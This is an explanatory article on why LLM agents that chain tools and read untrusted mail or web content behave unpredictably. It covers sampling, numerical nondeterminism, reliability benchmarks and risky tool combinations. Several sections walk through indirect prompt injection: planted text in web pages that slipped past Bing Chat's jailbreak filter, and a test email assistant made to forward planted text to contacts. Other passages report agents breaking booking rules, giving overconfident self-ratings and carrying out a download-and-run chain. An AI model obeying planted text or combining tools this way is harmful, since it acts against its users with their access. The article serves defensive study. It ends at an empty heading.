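# Unpredictable behaviour of LLM agents that chain tools and read untrusted content

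## What is a tool-using agent, and which of its inputs are untrusted?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. A chatbot shows that output to a person. An LLM agent combines the same kind of model with a program that reads the output, carries out any requests in it to use software, and feeds the results back to the model, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. The software functions that the model can request are the agent's tools, and they can be almost anything with a programming interface, such as a web search, a command line, a mailbox or a payment service. Such agents are hard to predict mainly because nobody writes the sequence of actions in advance, and because some of the text that shapes the sequence comes from people unknown to both the user and the developer.

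The running example is an office assistant with four tools. `read_mail` searches the user's mailbox and returns messages, `find_contact` looks up a name in the address book, `send_mail` sends a message, and `create_event` puts an entry in the calendar. The user types, "Sort out the meeting with Dana's team next week." The request doesn't include an address, day, hour or list of guests. The assistant has to look these up, and most of them are in mail that other people wrote.

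### The loop

The ordinary program around the model is the runtime. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the company's documentation for developers, describes the exchange between runtime and model in five steps, and OpenAI's *Function calling* gives nearly the same five. For the office assistant they come to this:

1. The runtime builds the context, which is all the text the model sees at a given step. At the start it holds the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the four tools and the user's sentence.
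2. The model produces output. Here the output is a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments: `read_mail`, with "Dana" as the search term.
3. The runtime runs the function. The model never receives the function's code, only its description and its result.
4. The runtime adds the call and the result (say, three messages from Dana and one from a colleague of hers) to the context and sends the whole of it to the model again.
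5. The model produces output from the longer context. If that is another tool call, steps 3 and 4 repeat. If it is plain text, the user gets it as the answer and the run ends.

In step 2, the model only outputs a function name and some arguments. No mail is sent until the runtime acts on that output, so a developer can inspect the call and refuse it first. The developer may not get this chance when the model's provider runs the tool. Anthropic runs web searches and a few other tools on its own servers, where one request can trigger several searches in a row, and the calls have usually finished by the time the developer's program sees them.

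A round can also contain more than one call. OpenAI tells developers to assume several per response, and by default the model determines how many calls to make and which tools to use. A developer can restrict this by allowing only some of the tools, forcing a particular one, or turning on a strict mode that makes the arguments follow a declared schema. Strict mode ensures that `send_mail` gets a recipient and a body, but not that the recipient is the right person.

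The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or refuses, or when its output reaches a length limit. Developers also commonly set a maximum number of rounds, according to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide by two of the company's staff. The context grows until the loop ends. Unless the runtime trims it, a sentence from the first message the agent opened is still in the input five calls later, when the model fills in a recipient. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the same cycle of prompt, tool calls and results, according to the company's *How the agent loop works*.

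### Agents and workflows

A programmer could handle Dana's meeting without an agent by writing a program that fetches her latest messages, has a model extract the proposed times, compares them with the calendar and shows the user a draft reply. Anthropic calls such a system a workflow, because models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and reserves the word agent for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use.

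The difference matters most when the input is odd. In the workflow, a strange sentence in one of Dana's messages can make the model extract the wrong time, but it cannot add a recipient, because the programmer fixed the recipient and the model's output never reaches that field. In the agent, the same sentence can add a recipient, because the model reads it before producing every later call, including the recipient.

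Anthropic's guide for developers advises choosing the simplest design that does the job. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they behave more consistently, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. It warns that an agent's errors can compound, and describes the autonomy of agents as ideal for scaling tasks "in trusted environments". An office assistant does most of its work in email, however, and a mailbox that accepts messages from anyone on the internet is not a trusted environment.

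### Traces and side effects

The trace of a run is the record of its tool calls and its final answer. In one plausible trace, the office assistant calls `read_mail` and finds that one of Dana's messages proposes Tuesday at ten and asks for a colleague, Priya, to join. It then calls `find_contact` to get Priya's address, `create_event` to schedule the meeting for that time, and `send_mail` to confirm, and it tells the user that the meeting is set. Another plausible trace has two calls, `read_mail` and a `send_mail` asking Dana which day she prefers. Both traces fit the request. A tool chain is a sequence of calls that the model chooses step by step, and the number of possible chains rises quickly with the number of tools and steps.

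Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, give the trace a formal shape. They propose a defence that learns from recorded runs which actions are normal for a given agent, and for this they write a run as

τ = (u, c₁, …, cₙ), with cᵢ = (tᵢ, Aᵢ, rᵢ),

where u is the user's prompt and each call cᵢ has a tool name tᵢ, a set of arguments Aᵢ and a return value rᵢ. For each argument they also record where its value came from (the prompt or one of the earlier calls) and whether the model copied it word for word, derived it or made it up. In the longer of the two traces above, the user supplied one argument, the name "Dana". The day, the hour and the name "Priya" came from a message, the address came from the address book, and the model composed the text of the confirmation. An instruction to disregard whatever strangers write would therefore leave the assistant with nothing to put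 in the calendar.

Their formula leaves out the final answer because their defence intercepts tool calls and has no effect on text. The answer is still worth keeping in the record, because if a planted sentence makes the assistant report that Dana has cancelled, the user may skip the meeting even though no harmful call took place.

Some tool calls only look things up, while others have side effects, which are changes in the world such as a sent message or a deleted file. Sequeira and colleagues sort an email agent's tools into three groups. Action tools send or delete mail. Trusted retrieval tools return data that the mail program manages itself, such as contacts and drafts. Untrusted retrieval tools return messages and attachments, whose contents outsiders can write. Under this scheme, the office assistant has two action tools (`send_mail` and `create_event`), one trusted retrieval tool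 (`find_contact`) and one untrusted retrieval tool (`read_mail`).

A retrieval tool is not always harmless, so the scheme is good only as a first approximation. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that a model can give information away merely by reading. If it requests a web address that an attacker controls, and the address contains the user's name, the attacker's server receives the name. None of the four tools in the example fetches web pages. Adding one that does would create a way for the contents of the mailbox to leak, even though the tool would be described as read-only.

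### Who can write into the context

An agent can use tools that its developers did not write. Through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, it can connect to another party's server and get a list of tools with their descriptions. Many agents also accept installed skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts. The runtime loads a skill into the context when a task matches it.

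Both routes bring in text from one more party, so the context of a typical agent has four kinds of author.

| Who writes it | What the model reads from them | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Standing instructions, descriptions of the developer's own tools | The assistant's role and its house rules |
| User | The request and any later replies | The sentence about Dana's team |
| Tool provider | Descriptions of outside tools, skills, error messages | A calendar company's description of `create_event` |
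| Stranger | Whatever the tools fetch: mail, attachments, web pages, comments in code | Messages from Dana, and from anyone else who has the user's address |

Untrusted content is any text the agent reads that someone other than the user or the developer can write or alter. This includes the last two rows. The label depends on who can control the text, not on whether they are honest. Dana's messages are untrusted even if she is an old friend, because the user did not write them and cannot be sure that she did.

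Tool providers are the easiest of the four to overlook. Sequeira and colleagues, for instance, assume that the tools' code is trustworthy and that an attacker's text arrives only in the results of untrusted retrieval. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, however, implementers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, which also holds the developer's own instructions, so an outside company's wording can appear alongside them. That wording can also change after installation, so a developer who read every description on the day of installation may not have read the ones in use today. The current draft of the protocol allows a server's set of tools to vary over time. Since the July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) has had servers attach caching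 information to the tool list, which an agent's software can use to work out how long to reuse the list.

Text from one row can also end up in another. A user who copies a paragraph from a website into the request has put a stranger's words in the user's row. Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which the attacker's site slips extra text into whatever the visitor copies. Strangers can also add text to the user's address book, because many mail programs save new correspondents automatically. A stranger can then choose the name under which `find_contact` will later find him. It is therefore useful to ask who could have written the particular text in any input, since the name of the tool that delivered it only partly settles this.

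Model developers try to teach models this distinction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, sets out a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. It assigns a level of authority to each instruction, with sources including OpenAI, developers and users. When a model follows an injection hidden in a tool's output, OpenAI counts this as a failure of the ranking, because the instruction had no authority. But the model has to apply the ranking itself as it reads. The runtime can only attach labels, and these don't always separate the sources cleanly. In Anthropic's interface, the result of a developer-run tool is returned as a marked block inside a message of the user type. Dana's mail therefore reaches the model in the same type of message as the user's request, and the model has to tell them apart by the marking, which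 it does not do reliably for reasons of design and training.

### Jailbreaks and planted text

Two attacks on language models often go by similar names but have different victims. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and types something designed to get the model past its provider's or developer's rules, for example to obtain an answer it would normally refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places text in content the agent will read, so that the agent does something its user did not intend. The agent acts with the user's own access to mail and calendar, and the user typically notices nothing.

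The same wording can serve in both attacks, but a defence against one does not automatically work against the other. When Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, it ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak. Similar text worked when it was placed in a web page, because the filter checked only what the user typed. Some stray instructions don't come from an attacker. Dana may write "please cancel whatever we had on Thursday" for a human reader, and an agent that was only supposed to arrange next week's meeting may start deleting appointments.

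The weakness was known before most of today's agents existed. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says the security company reported it privately on 3 May 2022; Preamble made it public on 22 September. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) had proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He was describing an example Riley Goodside had posted the day before, in which a text submitted to OpenAI's GPT-3 for translation contained an order to write something else, and the model complied. Willison compared this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. In these first cases the attacker was still the person supplying the input. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed the indirect form on real applications by planting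 text in pages that Bing Chat read in a browser sidebar and in code that GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, used for its suggestions. They also built a test assistant, similar to the office assistant above, that could read mail, send mail and look into an address book. One incoming message was enough to make it forward the planted text to the user's contacts. These were demonstrations and gave no success rate. The test assistant worked on prepared content, the sidebar tests used pages stored locally, and the attack on Copilot was much less effective when the planted comment was inside a larger program.

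## Why does an agent act differently when the request is the same?

If the user sends the request about Dana's team twice, with the same mailbox, calendar and address book, one run may book a time and the other may only ask Dana for one. Four things can cause this difference. The software that serves the model picks words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, the software's arithmetic can vary slightly between runs. Agents are also sensitive to wording and format, so rewording a request can change what they do. Finally, many requests, including this one, can be read in several ways.

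### Random sampling

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The serving software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one.

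When a chatbot samples an unusual word, it mostly changes the phrasing of the answer, but an agent's sampled words stay in its context and also influence every later tool call. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of agents that place medical orders, compared repeated runs at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7. At 0.7, both models varied more from run to run in both the steps they took and the orders they placed. In three of the four combinations of model and temperature, the median point at which runs diverged was the first action.

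However, lowering the temperature can make an agent less capable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperatures on the full set ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. With one of the agent programs, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 did about equally well at 0.2 and at 0, so developers need to measure the effect for the model they use.

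### Differences that remain at temperature zero

Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical input could give different outputs at temperature 0, even though that setting involves no random draw. Scores varied between runs at least as much as they did at the usual settings.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the difference to rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model to limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

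The order changes because the load on the server varies. A server handles requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how its programs split up the sums. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how busy the service is, although nobody else's text gets into the answer. Another common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor finish at unpredictable times, but the lab rejects this for the operations that models use when they produce text. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor and got exactly the same result each time.

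Most of these differences have no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks. The lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

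After the lab's engineers rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the method. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output, especially for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A developer who rents a model over the internet usually can't control the batch size, the operations or the processors.

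A small difference between two runs of an agent can grow, as a pair of runs from Bjarnason and colleagues illustrates. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B twice began work on the same problem in Django, a web framework, with the same 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first then searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, and it can't prove that the broader search made the difference. Early splits are typical, though. For DeepSWE-preview with one agent program, the median split came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0, so the lower setting delayed the split without preventing it.

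With fixed arithmetic on the server, a developer could replay a failed run exactly to help find the fault. No one could predict the first run, though, and a single new message in Dana's thread would change the input. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, add that tools can return different results on different occasions, which changes what the agent does next, however the model picks its words.

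### Several readings of one request

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested agents much like the office assistant, with ten simulated tools for contacts, mail, calendar and similar jobs. Each tool always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model and the servers behind it. The 19 tasks ranged from finding Alice's address and sending her a message to "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Each of six models did every task ten times at temperature 1.0, the default at most providers, producing 1,140 traces.

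To compare the traces, Yagubyan defines tool-sequence similarity. For two runs, the measure counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list of tool names into the other. This count is the edit distance. Then:

similarity of two runs = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer list)

The score for a task is the average over all pairs of runs. Suppose the office assistant handles Dana's meeting three times:

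- Run 1: `read_mail`, `find_contact`, `create_event`
- Run 2: `read_mail`, `find_contact`, `create_event`
- Run 3: `read_mail`, `create_event`

Runs 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1. Turning run 1 into run 3 takes one deletion from a list of three, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and the same holds for runs 2 and 3. The average of 1, 0.67 and 0.67 is 0.78.

A second measure, argument consistency, compares the values that the model fills in. At each step, it divides the number of arguments that two runs share by the number of distinct arguments in either. If two `create_event` calls have the same day and hour but different titles, they share two of four distinct arguments and score 0.5. Calls to different tools at the same step score 0, so this measure also partly reflects differences in tool choice.

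Across all models and tasks, tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied the search terms, date formats and message texts. Five of the six models scored between 0.87 and 0.92 on tool sequences, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71. The final answers almost never matched word for word, even when the tool calls did.

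Agents acted less consistently when requests were vague. On the four tasks that Yagubyan left ambiguous on purpose, argument consistency was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the others, and tool-sequence similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.89. Yagubyan concludes that clearer requests improve consistency more than a change of model does. The evidence is thin, because this conclusion compares two effect sizes on different scales. The choice of model also significantly affected tool sequences, though not arguments.

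When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests checking just those two calls against a reference run, which would miss the other 40%. The 60% figure is also less striking than it looks, because even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so the first two steps made up much of a typical run.

### When variation leads to failure

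Yagubyan scored every trace as right or wrong to check whether an argument consistency of 0.69 is a concern for an agent that sends mail. Overall, 77.1% of the traces were right. The figure was 90.2% where an agent's tool sequences were most alike from run to run (a similarity of at least 0.90) and 61.2% where they were less alike. Argument consistency had no significant relation to success (a correlation of 0.12, p = 0.31). Searching for "Alice" instead of "alice" did no harm, but skipping a lookup often did.

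The scoring partly explains this result. A trace counted as right only if it included every tool the task required, so an agent that sometimes left one out lost points on both measures. The scoring was more forgiving about arguments. It checked only certain key values, such as the recipient's address or the date, against a pattern, so two runs could word a message quite differently and both pass. Most of the variation in arguments was therefore harmless in these tasks, but a mistake in a few arguments can still do serious harm. For example, the office assistant could call the right tools in the usual order and still send the confirmation to the wrong Dana.

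In the medical study *Same Patient, Different Order*, when the Llama model placed orders in a case, repeated runs that took different paths always ended with different sets of orders. The Qwen model sometimes took different paths but placed the same orders.

Yagubyan's study is also small. It has one author, and it tested three or four tasks per category at a single temperature with a single set of standing instructions. Its models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer current. It excluded Claude Haiku 3.5, which produced malformed tool calls in more than 15% of cases, so the averages describe only agents that got the format right. The simulated tools never varied, so real agents may well be less consistent.

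### Succeeding every time

Someone who uses an assistant every week needs it to work every time. The measure for this is pass^k, the probability that an agent solves a task in all of k runs. If each run independently succeeds with probability 0.9, the probability that all eight of eight runs succeed is 0.9⁸, or 43%. An agent with this success rate, run once a week, is more likely than not to fail at least once in eight weeks.

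Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task m times and counting the successes, c. They then work out what share of all possible selections of k runs contains only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k), averaged over all tasks,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a task that an agent solves in 8 of 10 runs, pass^5 is 56 ÷ 252, or 0.22.

On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview with one agent program solved 34.4% of the problems on an average try. It solved 52.9% at least once in five tries and 15.5% all five times. If every problem had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, the agent would succeed five times in a row on only about 0.5% of them. The actual figure is far higher because the agent solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Multiplying an agent's average success rate by itself therefore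 underestimates how often it succeeds repeatedly on a mixed set of tasks.

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or just that it is weak. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using a measure called outcome consistency, which is (2p − 1)² for a task with an observed success rate of p. A task the agent solves in 8 of 10 runs scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, one it solves half the time scores 0, and one it always solves or always fails scores 1.

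### Twelve measures of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in this Princeton University study. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant that can browse the web, run code and read files. τ-bench simulates customer service. They used 26 of its airline tasks and dropped 24 others because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent did every task five times. They set the temperature to 0 except for reasoning models, which ran at their providers' default settings because developers cannot set their temperature.

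Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online companion, publishes the scores. All twelve range from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, but they measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Metric | What it measures | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions | 0.77–0.90 |
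| Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Resource use | Whether runs have similar costs | 0.68–0.81 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, relative to normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| Environment robustness | Accuracy with changed interfaces, relative to normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy with rephrased requests, relative to normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
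| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

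Some of the weakest results came from repeated runs. The agents were better at choosing the same kinds of action than at taking them in the same order, and their costs on GAIA varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attributed to larger models having more ways to solve a task. An agent can also score high on consistency by failing regularly. The least accurate agent on the tracker, which gets 16.7% of tasks right, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency for this reason. With only five runs per task, the formula also somewhat overstates the consistency of erratic agents, so a task with a true success rate of one half would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. GAIA agents use the live web, so some of the variation there may come from pages that changed between runs.

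To test rephrased requests, the researchers had GPT-4o write five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. For example, a question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower might end in "latest census pls". Most of the newer models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline request leads to only a few valid tool calls however the customer words it, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can start a completely different web search. Some of the measured loss may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, or from noise, since a single task on τ-bench is worth almost four percentage points.

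Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed interfaces. In the fault test, a program disturbed 20% of calls with faults such as timeouts and server errors. However, according to the published pseudocode, the program also retried each disturbed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. At those rates, the model saw a fault in only about one call in fifty, which makes the high scores less reassuring. The interface test renamed fields (`flight_number` became `flightNumber`), wrote 14:00 as 2:00 PM and put answers inside an extra layer of data. The researchers note that real changes, such as a new version of a tool's interface, can be much larger.

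### Does the agent know when it is likely to fail?

Inconsistency would be easier to manage if agents could flag their own doubtful runs. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude family, are clearly better calibrated, meaning their average confidence is closer to their average success rate. Even so, every agent was overconfident on τ-bench.

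Discrimination matters more than calibration to a user who has to decide which results to check. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the user find the 20% that failed. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated, and in some of the newest models it got worse. For most models on τ-bench, keeping only the high-confidence answers was no better than keeping a random selection. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than random.

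The safety metrics cover broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong amounts were the most common violation. A language model judged these cases, which adds uncertainty.

### Is consistency improving?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Princeton's tracker covers no models released after May 2026, and its newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than their predecessors. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models before them. The final version of the study blocked several ways for GAIA agents to access the correct answers. It also corrected the formula for outcome consistency,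 which had given a score of 0 to every task with mixed results. The scores of 30% to 75% that still circulate come from the earlier draft and use the old formula.

*New Paper*, a plain-language account of that draft by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives reasons why they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Very high accuracy might also make the remaining errors tolerable even if nobody can predict them, though for unsupervised, high-stakes work they would want accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. Reliability may also be improving quickly, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their data reaches perfect reliability in about three years. They don't think progress will be linear, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

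Developers can also train for consistency directly. Abichandani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with a reward for acting in equivalent ways from the same starting point. This cut a measure of run-to-run variation by up to 30.9% on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and by up to 50.5% on another benchmark, ToolSandbox. Variation fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and the agents got further with their tasks in all eight.

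## Why does choosing tools during the run make behaviour harder to foresee?

A reviewer of an ordinary program can work from its control-flow graph, a map of every branch the code can take. The reviewer can trace each path that leads to sending an email and check what must be true before the program sends it. Testers use the same map to measure coverage, the share of statements or branches that their tests have run.

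The office assistant's code also has such a graph, but it is only a loop with one branch, which either runs a tool call or shows the final answer. The graph doesn't show the order of the tools, because the model chooses it during the run. Tests can therefore cover every line of the runtime without trying the chain in which the assistant reads a stranger's message and then writes to the user's contacts. As Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, developers have no widely accepted standard for how much testing of an agent is enough.

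### Counting the possible chains

With four tools, there are 4 possible chains of one call, 4² of two calls, and so on. For runs of up to six calls, the total is

4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ + 4⁶ = 5,460.

An agent with ten tools can make 1,111,110 different chains of up to six calls. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with an average of about 50 tools each, and 50 tools allow roughly 16 billion such chains. These totals count only which tools are called and in what order, not the inputs they receive. `send_mail`, for example, accepts any recipient and any text, so a single chain that includes it can produce a practically unlimited number of different runs.

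Most of these chains never occur. The request about Dana's team gives the assistant no sensible reason to create six calendar entries in a row, and `send_mail` is of little use until the assistant has an address. Yagubyan's agents mostly used tools in the same order when they repeated a task. The number of possible chains still matters to a tester because the likely ones depend on the input. An odd message can lead the agent into a chain that nobody has tried, and an attacker can keep rewriting a message until that happens. A tester therefore can't assume that a chain is low-risk because it rarely occurs in normal use.

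### The limits of prediction

When agents can write and run their own programs, no algorithm can correctly predict, for every agent and input, whether the agent will run a dangerous program. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves this using an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will run the dangerous one means predicting whether the harmless one finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

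Real computers have limited memory and time, which makes the prediction possible in principle, but Franco and Gershenson show that it is PSPACE-complete. It is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with input size. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

The result rules out a checker that works for every agent, but a developer may still be able to prove something about a particular agent, especially a restricted one. The agents in the proof can have a computer run any program, whereas the office assistant can only call four fixed functions.

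### How a small difference redirects a run

The assistant might search the mailbox for "Dana" in one run and for "Dana team meeting" in another. The first search returns her latest message, in which she moves the meeting to Wednesday. The second returns an older thread that lists the meeting for Tuesday. Even if every later call is reasonable given what the model has read, the assistant books the wrong day in the second run.

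Wu and colleagues tested how reliably a prompt can make an agent follow a particular tool chain. They generated a prompt for each of 200 chains and ran each prompt ten times. The agents followed the intended chain in 27% of runs. In the others, they often lacked something the chain needed, filled in a wrong argument or took a detour. The researchers' program then compared the traces with the intended chains and kept revising the prompts, which raised the share to 95%. Careful tuning can therefore make agents fairly predictable for a single prompt, but users don't tune their requests this way.

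Some differences between runs are not worth preventing. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose comparing runs only on the properties that later steps depend on. For a calendar entry, these would be the day, hour and guests. Two runs that agree on them count as equivalent, even if they took different paths or gave the entry different titles.

### Do errors add up over many steps?

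If a run has 20 steps that must all go right, and each goes right with probability 0.98, the run succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%. With 40 steps, the probability falls to 45%. Huo and colleagues report that agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve an issue in a software project.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they usually aren't. An agent might never err on 90% of its tasks but err on one step in five in the remaining 10%. Its average error rate would still be 2% per step, yet it would complete about 90% of its 20-step tasks instead of the 67% given by the formula. As with repeated runs, the average is misleading when some tasks are much harder than others.

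Errors can also cause further errors. Huo and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands the user's instruction in its first step and builds on the mistake until it gets stuck in an endless loop, but they don't measure how often errors spread this way. Spreading can make a failure worse, since one misread name can lead to a wrong address, a wrong invitation and a wrong confirmation. It doesn't change the 67%, because the formula already counts a run as failed after one error.

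Agents sometimes notice an error and repair it, which the formula also leaves out. If the agent in the first example repaired half of its errors, the effective error rate would be 1% per step and 82% of runs would succeed. *PALADIN* (2025) describes agents with recovery logic for failed tool calls. Repair is easiest when the tool returns an error message, but if `find_contact` returns the wrong Dana, the result looks normal. The user can delete a wrong calendar entry but can't take back a sent email. For actions that can't be undone, Mandl and colleagues suggest a check before the call.

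### Harmless calls that do harm together

An agent that chooses its tools during a run can combine routine operations into a harmful sequence without anyone intending it. A backup program, for example, may list the files in a folder, encrypt copies of them and delete the old versions. If someone does the same to another person's only copies and keeps the key, it is ransomware. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used ransomware to illustrate how a malicious user can ask a chatbot for harmless-looking functions in separate conversations and then combine them. A filter that checks one answer at a time will pass each function, and checking every combination would be impractical.

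The office assistant, for example, needs `read_mail` and `send_mail` for almost every task, and with both it can forward a private message to a stranger.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents may reach a forbidden capability by combining what they can do, even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest case has three capabilities and one rule, under which having the first two gives access to the third. The proof also shows that a common kind of diagram, in which every arrow leads from one capability to one other, misses this danger because it can't express that two capabilities are needed at once.

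*Runaway Reaction* (2026) makes a related argument about skills, which it treats as sets of capabilities. It counts every order in which an agent could use some or all of a skill's capabilities, each at most once. A skill with two capabilities has four such orders. Two of these skills with no capability in common have 64 between them, and 56 of those combine capabilities from both skills. If all 64 are safe, each skill is safe alone, but two skills that are each safe alone can still be unsafe together.

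Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how common such combinations are among 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They labelled each skill with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden combinations. 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination on their own. An automatic scan flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills.

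Most of the flags were false alarms. A human reviewer, helped by two language models, checked a sample of 200 and upheld about 18% of the flagged combinations, after weighting for how common each type was. Wang and colleagues estimate from this that about 4% of all pairs are truly risky, though this requires an additional assumption. That would still be more than 8,000 pairs in one registry, and checking skills one at a time would catch none of them.

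A risky pair makes a harmful chain possible, but the model still has to produce it. When the researchers directly asked for a file to be downloaded and run, Claude Haiku 4.5 requested the download in all 39 trials and the full chain in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate control that kept the request the same, compliance was highest with no skills installed (17 of 18 trials), so the experiment doesn't show that installing a risky pair makes harmful behaviour more likely. The differences between models do show that the same set of tools can be much more dangerous with one model than with another, so a change of model also calls for new tests.

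### Tool sets that change after testing

A test result holds for the tools the agent had when it was tested. If the developer of the office assistant adds a fifth tool, the number of possible chains of up to six calls rises from 5,460 to 19,530. All 14,070 additional chains contain the new tool, so no earlier test could have covered them.

Adding a tool also makes earlier results for the other 5,460 chains less certain, because the new tool's description is in the context at every step, including steps where the model chooses between the old tools. For example, the model might use a new `schedule_meeting` tool instead of `create_event` and so bypass the checks a developer built around `create_event`. If the tools come from a Model Context Protocol server, whose list can change over time, this can happen between two runs on the same day.

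Retesting everything after each change is slow. Wang and colleagues built a checker that takes less than a millisecond per installation to compare a new skill's capabilities with those of the skills already installed. It checks only for their ten forbidden combinations, and it relies on the same automatic labels that produced many false alarms.

### How testers respond

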